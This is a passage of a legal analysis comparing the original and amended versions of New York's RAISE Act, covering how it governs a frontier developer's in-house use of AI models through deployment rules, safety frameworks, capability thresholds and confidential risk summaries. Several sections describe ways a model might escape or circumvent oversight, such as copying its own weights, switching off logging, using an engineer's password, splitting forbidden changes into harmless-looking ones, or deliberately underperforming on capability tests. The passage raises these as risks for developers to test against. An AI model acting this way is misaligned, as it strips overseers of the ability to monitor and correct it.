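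**Outside testers.** An independent laboratory that tests the model is clearly a third party, but the exception for evaluation applies. Delaney and colleagues mention that contractors had three weeks to test OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. That access would not have been deployment under either version of the Act. If the company lets a laboratory keep the model for a year for unrelated research, evaluation may no longer be the primary purpose.

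**Business partners.** A partner that receives an early version for its own work is a third party, and no exception applies. For example, Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic, another large developer, had an early version of its Mythos Preview model available in-house from 24 February 2026. On 7 April the company announced the model, which it released to a small set of cybersecurity partners with no plan to make it generally available.

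Under the original definition, Anthropic would have deployed the model during those six weeks as soon as its staff used it for anything beyond the exempt purposes. Under the amended definition, deployment would have begun when the partners got access, if they received it mainly to improve their own security rather than to evaluate the model. The small number of partners would not have mattered, because access for one third party is enough.

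A developer that rents servers stores its model's weights on another company's machines. That company is a third party, but the developer does not normally allow it to use, modify or copy the model for its own purposes. Renting servers is therefore probably not deployment under the amended text.

### Eight uses under the two texts

The table is for a case where the Act covers model A and the developer has not yet released it. *Red-teaming* means attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

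| Use of model A | Original text | Amended text |
|---|---|---|
| Staff write code for the company's own software | Deployment; nearly certain | Not deployment; certain |
| Staff do office work, such as drafting contracts | Deployment; nearly certain | Not deployment; certain |
| Staff produce synthetic data to train model B | Deployment; likely, but open to dispute | Not deployment; certain |
| Researchers plan and run experiments for model B | Deployment; likely, but open to dispute | Not deployment; certain |
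| Staff red-team model A | Not deployment; nearly certain | Not deployment; certain |
| Contractors do ordinary company work on company systems | Deployment; nearly certain | Not deployment; likely |
| An affiliate uses the model in its own business | Deployment; nearly certain | Deployment; more likely than not |
| A partner previews the model for its own work | Deployment; certain | Deployment; nearly certain |

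Under the original text, the answer for synthetic data would be different if the company used the data to train A itself, because that would fall within the exception for developing "the frontier model". The answers for contractors and affiliates under that text are nearly certain because it hardly matters whether they are third parties. If they are, the company has made the model available to them, and if not, their work is the company's own use.

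### The example company's three uses

Under the original text, the example company's use of the model for in-house coding would have counted as deployment from the first day. Using it to build the successor would probably have counted too, but the safety tests would not have.

One use outside the exceptions was enough to count as deployment, so the company would have needed its safety documents by 1 February because of the coding alone, regardless of the dispute about building the successor.

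The dispute would have mattered if the company had allowed staff to use the model only for tests and for research on its successor. That use would still have counted as deployment on the literal reading, but not on the opposite one. Under the opposite reading, the company could have used its most capable model to build an even more capable one without first preparing the documents.

Such a restriction would have been hard to enforce. Suppose an engineer uses the model to speed up a storage system that holds both the company's billing records and the successor's training data. The work serves both, and a log of the engineer's requests might not show which was the reason for it. A careful company would have prepared the documents before letting any staff use the model for anything other than testing or the model's own training.

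Under the amended text, none of the three uses is deployment, so the company can continue them indefinitely without publishing a transparency report. If it gives a customer access to the model on 1 June, that is deployment, and the report is due by that day.

### A model can be regulated without being deployed

Under the amended text, a developer can have duties before it deploys a model, and overlooking this is the most common mistake about the text. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) states that the law applies to developers "who make their models available in New York". That description, like the firm's December 2025 summary, leaves out models that a company only develops or operates in the state.

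The example company owes every duty of a large frontier developer except the transparency report, because none of the other duties depends on deployment. If it relied on the law firm's description, it might wrongly conclude that the Act does not apply to it, because it does not make its model available to anyone.

A transparency report is due only when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. While a model stays in-house, the developer sends its summaries of internal-use risk to DIGIT in confidence. Gluck's comparison could mislead readers on this point, because it describes the transparency report as requiring a public summary of any catastrophic risk assessment from internal use.

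Releasing a model does not end the duties on internal use either. Delaney and colleagues define internal use to include in-house work with both unreleased models and versions of released models that have greater capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. The statute does not say this explicitly, but its wording is consistent with it, since it refers to the internal use of a developer's "frontier models" without limiting the phrase to unreleased ones. If the example company releases its model with filters that block questions about weapons, and its researchers keep using a version without them, the company has deployed the model and still has to manage the risks of using the unfiltered version in-house.

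## Preparing the required safety documents

Both versions of the act require developers to describe in writing how they guard against extreme harm. The original version required a large developer to have a safety and security protocol before it deployed a model, even if only for ordinary in-house work, but the amended version requires a large frontier developer to have a frontier AI framework whether or not anyone uses its model.

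### The original protocol and its tests

The New York State Senate's print of the passed bill gave the protocol five elements:

- reasonable protections and procedures that, if they worked, would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm";
- reasonable cybersecurity, including physical security, against unauthorized access or misuse, even by sophisticated attackers;
- a detailed procedure for testing the model;
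- whatever the developer or a third party needed in order to comply with the Act;
- the senior staff responsible for compliance.

The testing procedure had to cover whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and six things that might increase that risk: misuse, modification, more computing power, combination with other software, escape from the developer's or user's control, and use in creating another frontier model. Of these, escape and the creation of further models matter most for a model that stays in-house.

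To test for escape, testers might give the model a routine coding task on an isolated copy of the company's network, then check whether it tried to copy its own weights, switch off the logging software or give itself wider permissions. When only the company's own staff use the model, no customer can notice a failure that the developer has missed.

Because the example company's staff use the model to build a successor, the company would have had to consider its own plans when testing whether the model could be used to create another frontier model. It could have checked, for instance, whether training data written by the model passed hidden flaws on to the successor. The testing procedure only had to address ways of creating a model that would increase the risk of critical harm. The company could have argued that a successor built by the same staff under the same safeguards added no risk,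 but a more capable successor may be riskier even if nothing else changes.

The bill required these tests indirectly, by requiring the developer to "implement" its written protocol. A developer that described tests but never ran them would not have implemented it. Mondaq also treats testing before deployment as compulsory, although its summary mentions the test for creating another model but not the one for escape.

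### What had to happen before the first in-house use

Before deploying the model, the developer had to put the protocol into practice and conspicuously publish a copy, with redactions if necessary. It also had to send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. The example company would have had to finish these steps by 31 January 2027, the day before its engineers start coding with the model. Even a trial with one engineer would have had to wait until they were done.

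The company could have gone years without writing a protocol if staff had used the model only in ways the exceptions covered, which were to test its safety and train it further.

Publishing the protocol would not necessarily have revealed a new in-house model. The bill required developers to review the protocol annually to account for changes in the capabilities of their "frontier models". The plural suggests that one protocol could cover several models. A company that already sold a frontier model could have used a new one in-house under its existing protocol, if the tests and safeguards suited both. The example company has no earlier model, so publishing its first protocol would have revealed that it was about to use one.

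If the annual review led to a material change, the developer had to publish the new version and send it to the two state bodies. The bill set no deadline for this and did not require the developer to give reasons.

### Test records

The developer also had to record the specific tests and results behind any assessment that the Act or its own protocol required, in enough detail "for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". To replicate the escape test, an outside laboratory would have needed to know the tasks, the tools and permissions available to the model, the number of attempts and the rule for deciding what counted as an attempt to escape.

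Outsiders could not repeat the tests whenever they liked, because the developer did not have to give them the model or publish the records. Nor did it have to send the records to the state, which had a right to see only the protocol. The records would have been useful mainly in a lawsuit, or if the developer hired someone to check its work. The developer had to make them "as and when reasonably possible", which probably excused writing up a test late but not failing to write it up at all.

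The developer had to keep the test records, the unredacted protocol and the dates of the protocol's revisions for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. If the example company had used the model for ordinary work from 1 February 2027 until 31 January 2030, it would have had to keep these records until 31 January 2035.

For a model used only within the exceptions, this period never started, because such use did not count as deployment. The developer also had no duty to make the records, since the Act required them only as a step before deploying a model. If tests showed that a model was very good at designing biological weapons and the company decided not to use it, the Act would have let the company delete the results immediately, even though they would have been of great interest to the state.

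If the company changed its mind a year later and gave the model to its engineers, it would have needed records of the tests its protocol required. A careful developer would therefore have kept those records from the start.

### The frontier AI framework

The amended text replaces the protocol with the framework. According to the New York State Senate's print, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish on its website a framework that describes in detail how it handles ten subjects:

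- (a) following national and international standards and industry best practice;
- (b) setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and checking models against them;
- (c) reducing the risks that these checks reveal;
- (d) reviewing the checks and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house;
- (e) using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- (f) updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
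- (g) securing unreleased model weights;
- (h) identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- (i) making sure through internal governance that staff carry out these processes;
- (j) assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists all ten subjects and describes the frameworks required by New York and California as identical. The list in Cybersecurity Law Report omits (j), so a developer that used it as a checklist would miss the only subject that is entirely about internal use.

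New York's wording differs from California's in requiring a description "in detail". Those words would strengthen the state's argument that a framework was inadequate if it dealt with internal use in a single sentence. Michael Atleson, a lawyer at DLA Piper, told Cybersecurity Law Report that frameworks might look no different without the words, and he may be right about companies that already publish long frameworks.

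The list names the topics a developer must cover but sets few standards for its safety practices. The Act defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a company cannot just write that it has no safeguards, but it otherwise chooses its own thresholds and precautions. Suppose the example company checks the logs of its model's activity once a month. Under the original text, the state could have argued that this was not a reasonable protection for a model that writes code all day. Under the amended text, monthly checks are probably enough if the company describes them properly and carries them out.

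A developer must also explain how it handles the use of third parties for assessment, but the Act does not require it to hire an auditor. A proposed second version of the law would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

### Securing unreleased weights

Subject (g) covers cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The Act does not define "unreleased". The word most clearly covers the weights of a model kept entirely in-house. Because it most naturally describes the weights themselves, it should also cover the weights of a model that customers can use through a chat service but cannot download.

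Because the law mentions internal parties, a framework must address hackers and also any employee who copies the weights to a private drive or secretly retrains the model to ignore a safeguard. The company might limit how much data can leave its servers, require two people to approve any change to the weights, and check regularly that the stored file has not changed.

In other ways, (g) is narrower than the original protocol's cybersecurity element, which also covered misuse. If an engineer with permission to use the model asks it to plan an attack, the engineer has neither changed nor moved the weights, so the amended text would require the company to deal with that engineer under (j) instead of (g).

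A model that copies its own weights to an outside server probably falls under (j) as well, because "parties" normally means people or organizations. The distinction should matter little in practice, since many barriers that stop a thief would also stop the model. But a company that assumes every attacker is human could write a framework that leaves out the model's own access to the company's systems.

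### Managing the risk from internal use

Subject (j) requires the developer to explain how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The Act does not define these mechanisms. At the example company, they might be software that records every command the model runs and a rule that an engineer must approve the code it writes. The model could get around them by editing the recording software, using an engineer's password, or splitting a forbidden change into several harmless-looking ones.

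The framework would need to describe how the company looks for such behavior and what happens when staff find it. It must also address risks in (j) other than circumvention, such as an employee using the model to help make a weapon.

The original text had no separate element for internal use. Its tests for escape and for the creation of another model addressed some of the same risks, but only when the developer was about to deploy the model. The amended text does not exclude training or testing from "internal use". Read literally, it therefore requires a framework to cover the risk that a model escapes during a safety test. A developer might argue that testing is evaluation, not use, but the amended text makes that distinction only for third-party access.

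The amended text no longer requires a specific test of whether a model could be used to create another frontier model. Using a model to build its successor is still internal use, so the framework must cover any catastrophic risk it poses. However, the company can decide how to assess that risk and may describe it as part of a general account of in-house coding and research. For the example company, this is the most important subject missing from the new list.

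How much a company must write under (j) also depends on the words "foreseeable and material" in the definition of catastrophic risk. Michael Borgia of Davis Wright Tremaine told Cybersecurity Law Report that these words let companies leave out risks they can plausibly consider unforeseeable or immaterial. This gives them considerable freedom with an in-house model, because they hold most of the evidence. Still, a company would have trouble calling circumvention of oversight unforeseeable in general, since the legislature specifically told it to consider that risk. It could more easily argue that its own model was not capable enough for the risk to be material.

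### When the framework is due

The Paypers reports that large frontier developers must have their frameworks online from the start of 2027. Because the duty does not depend on deployment, the example company needs a framework by 1 January, a month before its staff start using the model for ordinary work. Under the original text, it would have had until 31 January.

Atleson warned developers not to wait until the week before the deadline to start on the framework, because it takes a lot of planning. The company must follow the framework as well as publish it, and a breach can lead to a civil penalty. National Law Review advises developers to put someone in charge of each commitment and to keep evidence of how assessments and safeguards affected their decisions. The amended Act does not require developers to keep such evidence, and it has no equivalent of the original text's requirement to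 keep test records.

A developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. The original text did not require a justification. Suppose the example company decides on 1 March that an engineer no longer has to approve every piece of code the model writes. It can apply the new rule immediately and wait until 31 March to publish the change and the reasons for it.

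### The transparency report

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use.

A large frontier developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, the results of those assessments, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can publish all this in a longer document, such as the system card that companies often release with a model.

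A model used only inside the company never requires a report, so the example company could use its model for five years and replace it with three successors without publishing any test results. The original text would have required it to publish its testing procedure, but not the results. The internal-use summaries that the company sends to the state are confidential, so neither version requires a company to tell the public what it has found out about a model it never releases.

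If the company later releases the model, it may have to publish some of what it learned while using it in-house. The report it publishes must summarize assessments of catastrophic risk "from the frontier model" under the framework, and those include assessments of internal use. On the plain wording, the internal-use assessments belong in the report, with redactions where necessary, although the company could object that the legislature created a confidential channel for them.

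### Redactions and access for the state

Both versions of the act let a developer redact trade secrets from what it publishes, along with details that would endanger public safety or that the law requires it to keep confidential. The original version also allowed redactions to protect the privacy of employees and customers. The amended version drops privacy as a separate ground and adds the developer's cybersecurity and U.S. national security.

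The cybersecurity ground for redaction matters most for subjects (g) and (j), because precisely describing how a company guards its weights or monitors its model could help someone get past the defenses. Marian Waldmann Agarwal of Morrison Foerster told Cybersecurity Law Report that companies would probably redact their frameworks more heavily than their transparency reports. An in-house model is covered by a framework but has no transparency report.

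The amended text requires the developer to describe, in the published version, what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. A company that blacked out its whole chapter on internal use would have to justify that publicly. The original text did not require any explanation.

Under the original text, the state could see material that the developer had redacted from the published protocol. The attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services could each request access, and the developer could then withhold only what federal law required it to withhold. It could not withhold information merely because it was a trade secret. The amended text gives no official a similar right to see the full framework and does not require the developer to send the state the published version.

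DIGIT may be able to restore part of this access, because the Act allows it to consider rules on "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office". It is unclear from the wording whether such a rule could require companies to send the unredacted version. The Paypers reports that a new research center at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the safety frameworks "submitted by companies", although the Act does not yet require companies to submit them. Unless DIGIT adopts a further rule or a company cooperates, the reviewers may have only the text on the company's website.

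The amended text requires a developer to keep redacted information for five years. The Act does not specify when the five years begin, but publication is the most natural starting point. On that reading, the example company could destroy the redacted parts of its January 2027 framework in January 2032, even if staff were still using the model. Under the original text, it would have had to keep the unredacted protocol until five years after staff stopped using the model.

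### The example company's documents

The table lists the safety documents the example company needs for its in-house model under the original and amended versions of the Act. "Lost" and "gained" mark the amendments' main changes.

| Original text | Amended text |
|---|---|
| Safety and security protocol, in place before 1 February 2027 | Frontier AI framework, in place on 1 January 2027 |
| Tests for escape from control and for use in creating another frontier model | Gained: an explicit chapter on internal use, including circumvention of oversight. Lost: the named test for creating another model |
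| Test records that third parties could replicate, kept for the period of deployment plus five years | Lost: no test records required |
| Published copy with redactions, also sent to two state bodies | Published copy with redactions. Gained: an explanation of the redactions. Lost: the copies for the state |
| Nearly unredacted protocol, available to the two state bodies on request | Lost: no right of access to the full framework |
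| New version of the protocol after a material change, with no set deadline | Gained: new version within thirty days, with reasons |
| No regular summaries of risk | Gained: confidential summaries of internal-use risk for DIGIT, normally every three months |
| No transparency report | No transparency report unless the company releases the model |

Borgia told Cybersecurity Law Report that the protocol and the framework have much in common, but that the framework puts more emphasis on assessing and reducing risk. That is a fair description of the subjects the framework covers, but the original text was stronger on evidence because it required records that would have let an outsider work out exactly what the company had tested. A framework can convincingly describe how the company tests for circumvention without giving the state any record of whether the tests were good.

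If the example company had only trained and tested its model, it would not have needed any of the documents in the left-hand column. The amended text would still require the framework, so it is stricter for this kind of internal use.

The amendments, however, remove these requirements for the laboratory with $400 million in computing costs and no revenue. The original text would have required it to publish a protocol and keep test records before its researchers used the model for ordinary work, but the amended text lets it use the model throughout the laboratory without preparing any of these safety documents.

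## Deciding whether the model may be used in-house

Once its safety documents are ready, a developer has to decide whether staff may start using the model. Under the original text, a large developer could not put a model to ordinary in-house use if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended text has no such limit. Instead, a large frontier developer sets its own limit, publishes a description of how it applies that limit, and breaks the law if it does not follow the description.

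### The safeguards duty and the ban

The New York State Senate's print of the passed bill required a large developer to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" before deploying a frontier model. A separate subdivision banned deployment "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Because the ban covered the risk that remained after safeguards, even a company that had taken every available precaution would have had to keep its engineers from using the model if that risk was unreasonable.

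Both limits applied to ordinary in-house use because that use counted as deployment. If the example company's model had turned out to be dangerous, the ban would have stopped engineers from coding with it, and probably from using it to build its successor, but researchers could have kept training and testing it.

Use is ongoing, so a decision that was lawful on 1 February could have become unlawful later. If in May the company had let the model start training runs without approval, it would have had to reassess the risk and withdraw the permission if the risk had become unreasonable.

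The word "create" narrowed the ban to risks that came from using the model. A thief can copy weights from a server whether or not engineers use the model, so the company could have argued that the risk of theft did not count unless wider use made theft easier.

### What "unreasonable" would have required

The bill did not define "unreasonable". A court would probably have started from negligence law, in which judges often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it is likely to prevent. Suppose in-house coding carries a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an incident costing $5 billion. The expected loss is $5 million a year. A rule that engineers must approve every command the model sends outside the company would save an average of $2.5 million a year if it halved that chance. If the rule cost $1 million, a company could hardly justify leaving it out. If the true chance were 1 in 100,000,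 the same rule would save only $25,000 a year and look excessive.

Nobody can yet measure such probabilities well enough to tell the two cases apart. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, examined the published frameworks of twelve AI developers and found that none expressed acceptable risk as a combination of probability and severity. A court would have had to rely on cruder evidence, such as the developer's test results and the precautions its competitors took. But the bill required a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk, so a developer that went ahead after its model failed that test would have had a weak defense.

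The bill required no license or approval, so the developer would have judged the risk first. If the attorney general disagreed, a judge would have decided. The attorney general could have sued before any harm occurred and asked the court to order the company to stop using the model.

### The case for the ban and the objection to it

The case for the ban is strongest for models that stay in-house, because little else restrains their use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that companies often improve a released model after the public sees its problems, but face no such pressure with an in-house model. In-house models also tend to have fewer safeguards and more access to company systems than the versions customers get.

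A legal standard would also have limited how far a company could lower its precautions because its competitors had lowered theirs. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks measure risk against what competitors do. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, allowed the company to reduce its required safeguards if another developer had already created a similar danger without equivalent protection. Under the ban, a company could have cited its competitors' behavior in its defense, but a judge would have decided whether that defense was sufficient.

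The main objection to the ban is that developers could not have known in advance what it allowed. The bill contained no examples, offered no protection to companies that followed a recognized standard, and did not authorize any agency to issue guidance. Governor Hochul's complaint that the bill lacked specificity applies to this clause more than to most. Depending on how cautious it was, a company might have kept a harmless model from its engineers or treated every risk as reasonable until someone proved otherwise.

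The objection that the ban was vague is reasonable in borderline cases. But American courts apply equally open-ended standards in accident cases, and the ban would have been clear enough in extreme cases. A company whose model repeatedly tried to copy its own weights during tests would have known that it could not simply give the model to its engineers. The vagueness was a better reason to add guidance than to remove the ban, especially since the replacement does not define acceptable risk at all.

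### Thresholds, mitigations and review

In the New York State Senate's print of the amended text, three of the framework's ten subjects replace the ban: the developer's capability thresholds (b), its mitigations (c), and its review of test results and mitigations when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house (d).

The example company might set a threshold for how well its model can break into other computers. If the model reaches the threshold, the company might cut the model off from the internet. Before engineers start coding with the model, a committee would look at the test results and decide whether cutting it off is enough.

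The text does not specify what must follow from the review. The committee could find a serious risk, record it and approve the model anyway, if the framework allows it. The legislature's findings mention developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but they only explain the law's purpose and impose no duty.

Both versions of the Act leave other laws in place, so people harmed by an in-house model could still sue for negligence. A court would ask whether the company had acted reasonably. Such a suit normally comes after the harm, whereas the original Act's ban applied before any harm occurred.

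The three subjects have legal force only through the duty to comply with the framework. If the example company promises to disconnect a model that reaches the threshold and then leaves it connected, the attorney general can seek a penalty. Without that promise, leaving the model connected does not violate the Act.

### How much use is "extensive"?

The review in (d) accompanies a decision to use the model "extensively", a word the amended text does not define. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that neither New York's law nor California's indicates whether the word refers to the length or volume of use, the model's integration with other systems, or the company's reliance on its output. DIGIT could define the word under its power to adopt rules implementing the Act. Until it does, a developer can write a definition into its framework, and a court would probably accept a reasonable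 one.

Delaney and colleagues' guide to reporting internal risks lists facts that a company can record about its in-house models, including the number of staff with each kind of access, the permissions a model has, how much of its code goes into use without human review, and the computing used for experiments that AI models design. These facts suggest four workable measures of extensive use: staff numbers, share of computing, autonomy, and access to code and weights.

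To see how the measures differ, suppose the example company has 2,000 staff and uses its model as follows:

- For company code, 600 engineers use the model, which takes 5 percent of the company's computing. An engineer approves each change.
- For the successor, 12 researchers use it, with 35 percent of the computing. It works for up to two days without a check, can start training runs, and can reach the servers that hold the weights.
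- For safety tests, 20 testers use it, with 2 percent of the computing. It works unattended for up to ten hours, but on an isolated copy of the network.

| Use is extensive if | Company code | Successor | Safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 200 staff use the model | Yes | No | No |
| The model takes more than 10 percent of the company's computing | No | Yes | No |
| The model works for more than an hour without a human check | No | Yes | Yes |
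| The model can change company code or reach weights without approval | No | Yes | No |

Together, the company's uses are extensive by every measure, but the choice of measure matters if the company has only one of them. If it counted only staff, it could let the 12 researchers build the successor without a review, although that use has the most potential for harm. If it counted only computing, it could give the model to 600 engineers without a review. If it considered only autonomy, it would have to hold the review before its safety tests, although the review depends on the results of those tests.

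A sensible definition would count use as extensive if it passes either the staff limit or the access limit. On these figures, coding and the successor would require a review, but the tests would not. A court might object that "extensively" normally describes an amount, which fits staff and computing better than access. A company can avoid the dispute by promising a review in both cases, whatever "extensively" means in the statute.

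Gradual growth in access is another difficulty. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* observes that a model can move from experiments to everyday work without any moment that clearly counts as deployment. If the example company gave 20 more people access each week, it might never make a decision that triggered the review. Numerical limits solve this, because the company can check its access records and stop adding people at 200.

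### What developers have published about internal use

Large developers already publish frameworks for California's SB 53. New York's list of subjects matches California's, so these frameworks are the best guide to what companies will publish for New York. OpenAI (2026) published its SB 53 framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026 and described the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation.

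Stelling and colleagues report that Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, but they found the company's Responsible Scaling Policy more comprehensive. Version 2.2 of that policy dates from May 2025 and version 3.0 from February 2026. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 dates from September 2025, a week before California enacted SB 53.

These companies describe only loosely what triggers a review of in-house use. OpenAI applies its risk process to models it has deployed externally "and in some cases internally", and for in-house models it mentions only the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Subject (j) of the New York list is broader because it is not limited to circumvention. Delaney and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's examples of mitigations for "high-stakes internal deployments" in which the model might undermine human control. Anthropic's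 version 3.0 has a capability threshold for "high-stakes sabotage opportunities".

Anthropic's practice has been more specific than these phrases. Delaney and colleagues report that the company set aside 24 hours for a review before staff began using Mythos Preview. The review included checking whether the model was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic described the review in the model's system card, but the attorney general could enforce it under New York law only if the company's framework also promised it.

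The companies differ in how clearly they identify who decides. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Google DeepMind named three councils in version 2.0 of its framework, but version 3.0 refers only to an "appropriate governance function", according to Stelling and colleagues.

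The conditions that would block use are the least definite part:

- OpenAI may approve a model for internal use if the remaining risk is "within acceptable levels". If the risk is higher, the company promises not to deploy the model without further mitigations. It does not make clear in that promise whether "deploy" includes in-house use.
- Anthropic committed in version 2.2 to pause the training of more capable models if its safeguards fell short, but version 3.0 dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what competitors do.
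- Google DeepMind has thresholds for models that might act against their developer's intentions. It calls them exploratory and attaches no explicit criteria for accepting the risk.

Meta's framework, which Stelling and colleagues also studied, limits staff access more directly. If a model reaches Meta's "critical" level, only "a small number of experts" may have access.

OpenAI's firmest rule on in-house models is in its *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards for a model that reaches the "Critical" level during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". But OpenAI designates a newer document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its legal framework, and uses the older one partly for practices that go beyond what the law requires. If New York treated only the newer document as the company's framework, the attorney general could enforce the rule only as far as that document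 repeats it.

OpenAI's levels for loss of control also show why mitigations need to change with a model's abilities. At the second of three levels, a model can hide flaws in software well enough to get past expert review. The example company's rule that an engineer must approve each change would offer little protection against such a model. OpenAI calls most of these levels exploratory, so they may change.

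### How much the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organization SaferAI, scored each of the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, from 0 to 100 percent. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped them into four equally weighted areas: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment, and governance. They scored firm commitments higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored each area, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

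Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33 percent. Meta scored 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. Cohere had the lowest score, 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best developer on each criterion would have scored 51 percent, so companies could close much of the shortfall using known methods.

The twelve developers explained how they would review a model much better than they explained what would make them reject it. Nine scored at least 50 percent for their procedures for deciding whether to go ahead with a model. But none scored above 50 percent for a commitment to halt development if safeguards fell short, and eight scored 25 percent or less. The median score was 6 percent for measures against loss of control, which matter most when a model works inside the company's own systems.

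The study's standard is much more demanding than the statute's list of subjects, so a low score is not evidence that a framework breaks New York law. The researchers also did not examine what companies actually do. SaferAI had helped write one of the frameworks, that of the Emirati company G42. The scores are partly out of date, because the study used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and, according to the study's updated text, version 3 appeared after the assessment closed. The findings on wording are more useful here than the rankings, because they show how much freedom companies keep when they write their own rules.

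### Vague and testable commitments

A dispute in California shows how hard it can be to enforce an ambiguous promise. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports on OpenAI's February 2026 release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model the company had placed in its "high" category for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required special safeguards against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging research, and that the company had not put them in place.

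OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report published with the model. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this autonomy and relied on indirect ones. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

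The Midas Project could make its case because OpenAI had released the model and published a report on it. If the model had been used only in-house, outsiders would have had the framework but no report to compare it with. The state would have had to discover the problem by other means and then win the argument about the wording.

Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up AI research, and the later one is vaguer and harder to test. Version 2.0 referred to a substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. If an improvement took a year in that period, a model that cut the time to six months would have matched the example. Version 3.0 refers only to acceleration from "historical rates", which leaves the company to choose both the period and the amount.

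The example company could write its own commitments in either way:

| Subject | Vague wording | Testable wording |
|---|---|---|
| (b) Threshold | We assess whether a model poses significant risks. | A model fails if it tries to copy its weights or switch off logging in more than 2 of 200 tests. |
| (c) Mitigation | We apply safeguards as appropriate. | Only the 20 safety testers may use a model that has failed, on a network with no outside connection. |
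| (d) Review | Leadership reviews the results where necessary. | The head of security signs a decision before more than 200 staff get access, or before the model can change company code or reach weights without approval. |

Suppose the model tries to copy its weights in 30 of the 200 tests, and the company gives it to 600 engineers on 1 February anyway. Under the vague wording, the attorney general would find it very hard to prove a breach, because the company can reply that its leaders saw the results and considered the existing safeguards appropriate. The test results and access records would prove a breach under the testable wording.

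The amended text therefore gives companies a reason to be vague, since a precise promise is easier to break. Wording as vague as that in the middle column might not meet the requirement to describe each subject "in detail". Companies won't know how much detail is enough until a court rules.

A precisely worded limit can still be lenient. If the company had set its threshold at 150 failures out of 200, a model that failed 30 times would pass, and the company could give it to its engineers without violating its framework. Under the original text, the attorney general could still have asked a court to stop the engineers from using it.

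## Sending the state summaries of internal-use risk

Once staff are using a model in-house, the state's only regular source of information about the model's dangers is the developer's confidential summaries. Section 1422(2) of the amended text (New York State Senate print) requires a large frontier developer to send DIGIT a summary of "any assessment" of the catastrophic risk that internal use of its frontier models poses. The developer must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it requests in writing and DIGIT accepts. The original text did not require these summaries.

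### Whether a developer must make an assessment

The word "any" can be read in two ways. A developer may only have to summarize the assessments it has made, so a developer that has made none would have nothing to send. Or the duty to send a summary every three months may imply a duty to assess the risk at least that often.

The first reading fits the words better, because a duty to send summaries of any assessments does not by itself require a developer to carry out assessments. The drafters could have required assessments of internal use at a fixed interval, as they did when they told developers to review their frameworks "at least once per year", but they wrote no such rule. Davis Polk likewise describes the duty as covering "any assessments" of this risk. Delaney and colleagues read more into the law, describing it as requiring developers to produce reports on their safeguards and remaining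 risks. But they also call the New York and California laws "minimal" and say that developers have wide discretion over what to include.

A developer still cannot avoid the duty by never looking for risks. Item (j) of the framework requires it to describe how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, and it must then do what it has described. The developer must therefore make assessments, but it can choose how often. If the example company promises in its framework to make one assessment each January, it will have results to report in its April summary but may have no new ones for the next three. If it promises a new assessment every quarter, every summary will contain new results, and skipping an assessment would breach the framework.

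The Act does not specify what a developer should send after a quarter without an assessment. The safest course is to state briefly that there was none and give the date of the last one. Otherwise DIGIT could not tell whether the developer had no assessment to report or had missed a filing.

In another respect, the word "any" broadens the duty, because it covers unfavorable assessments as well as favorable ones. If the company's safety team concludes in February that the model could get past the monitoring software, and a second team concludes in March that it could not, the company has to summarize both findings.

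An assessment that finds little danger also counts as an assessment of catastrophic risk, because the next sentence of section 1422(2) refers to assessments of "the potential for catastrophic risk", which include studies that find none. A company might otherwise object that a study must find a risk to count, since the Act defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk.

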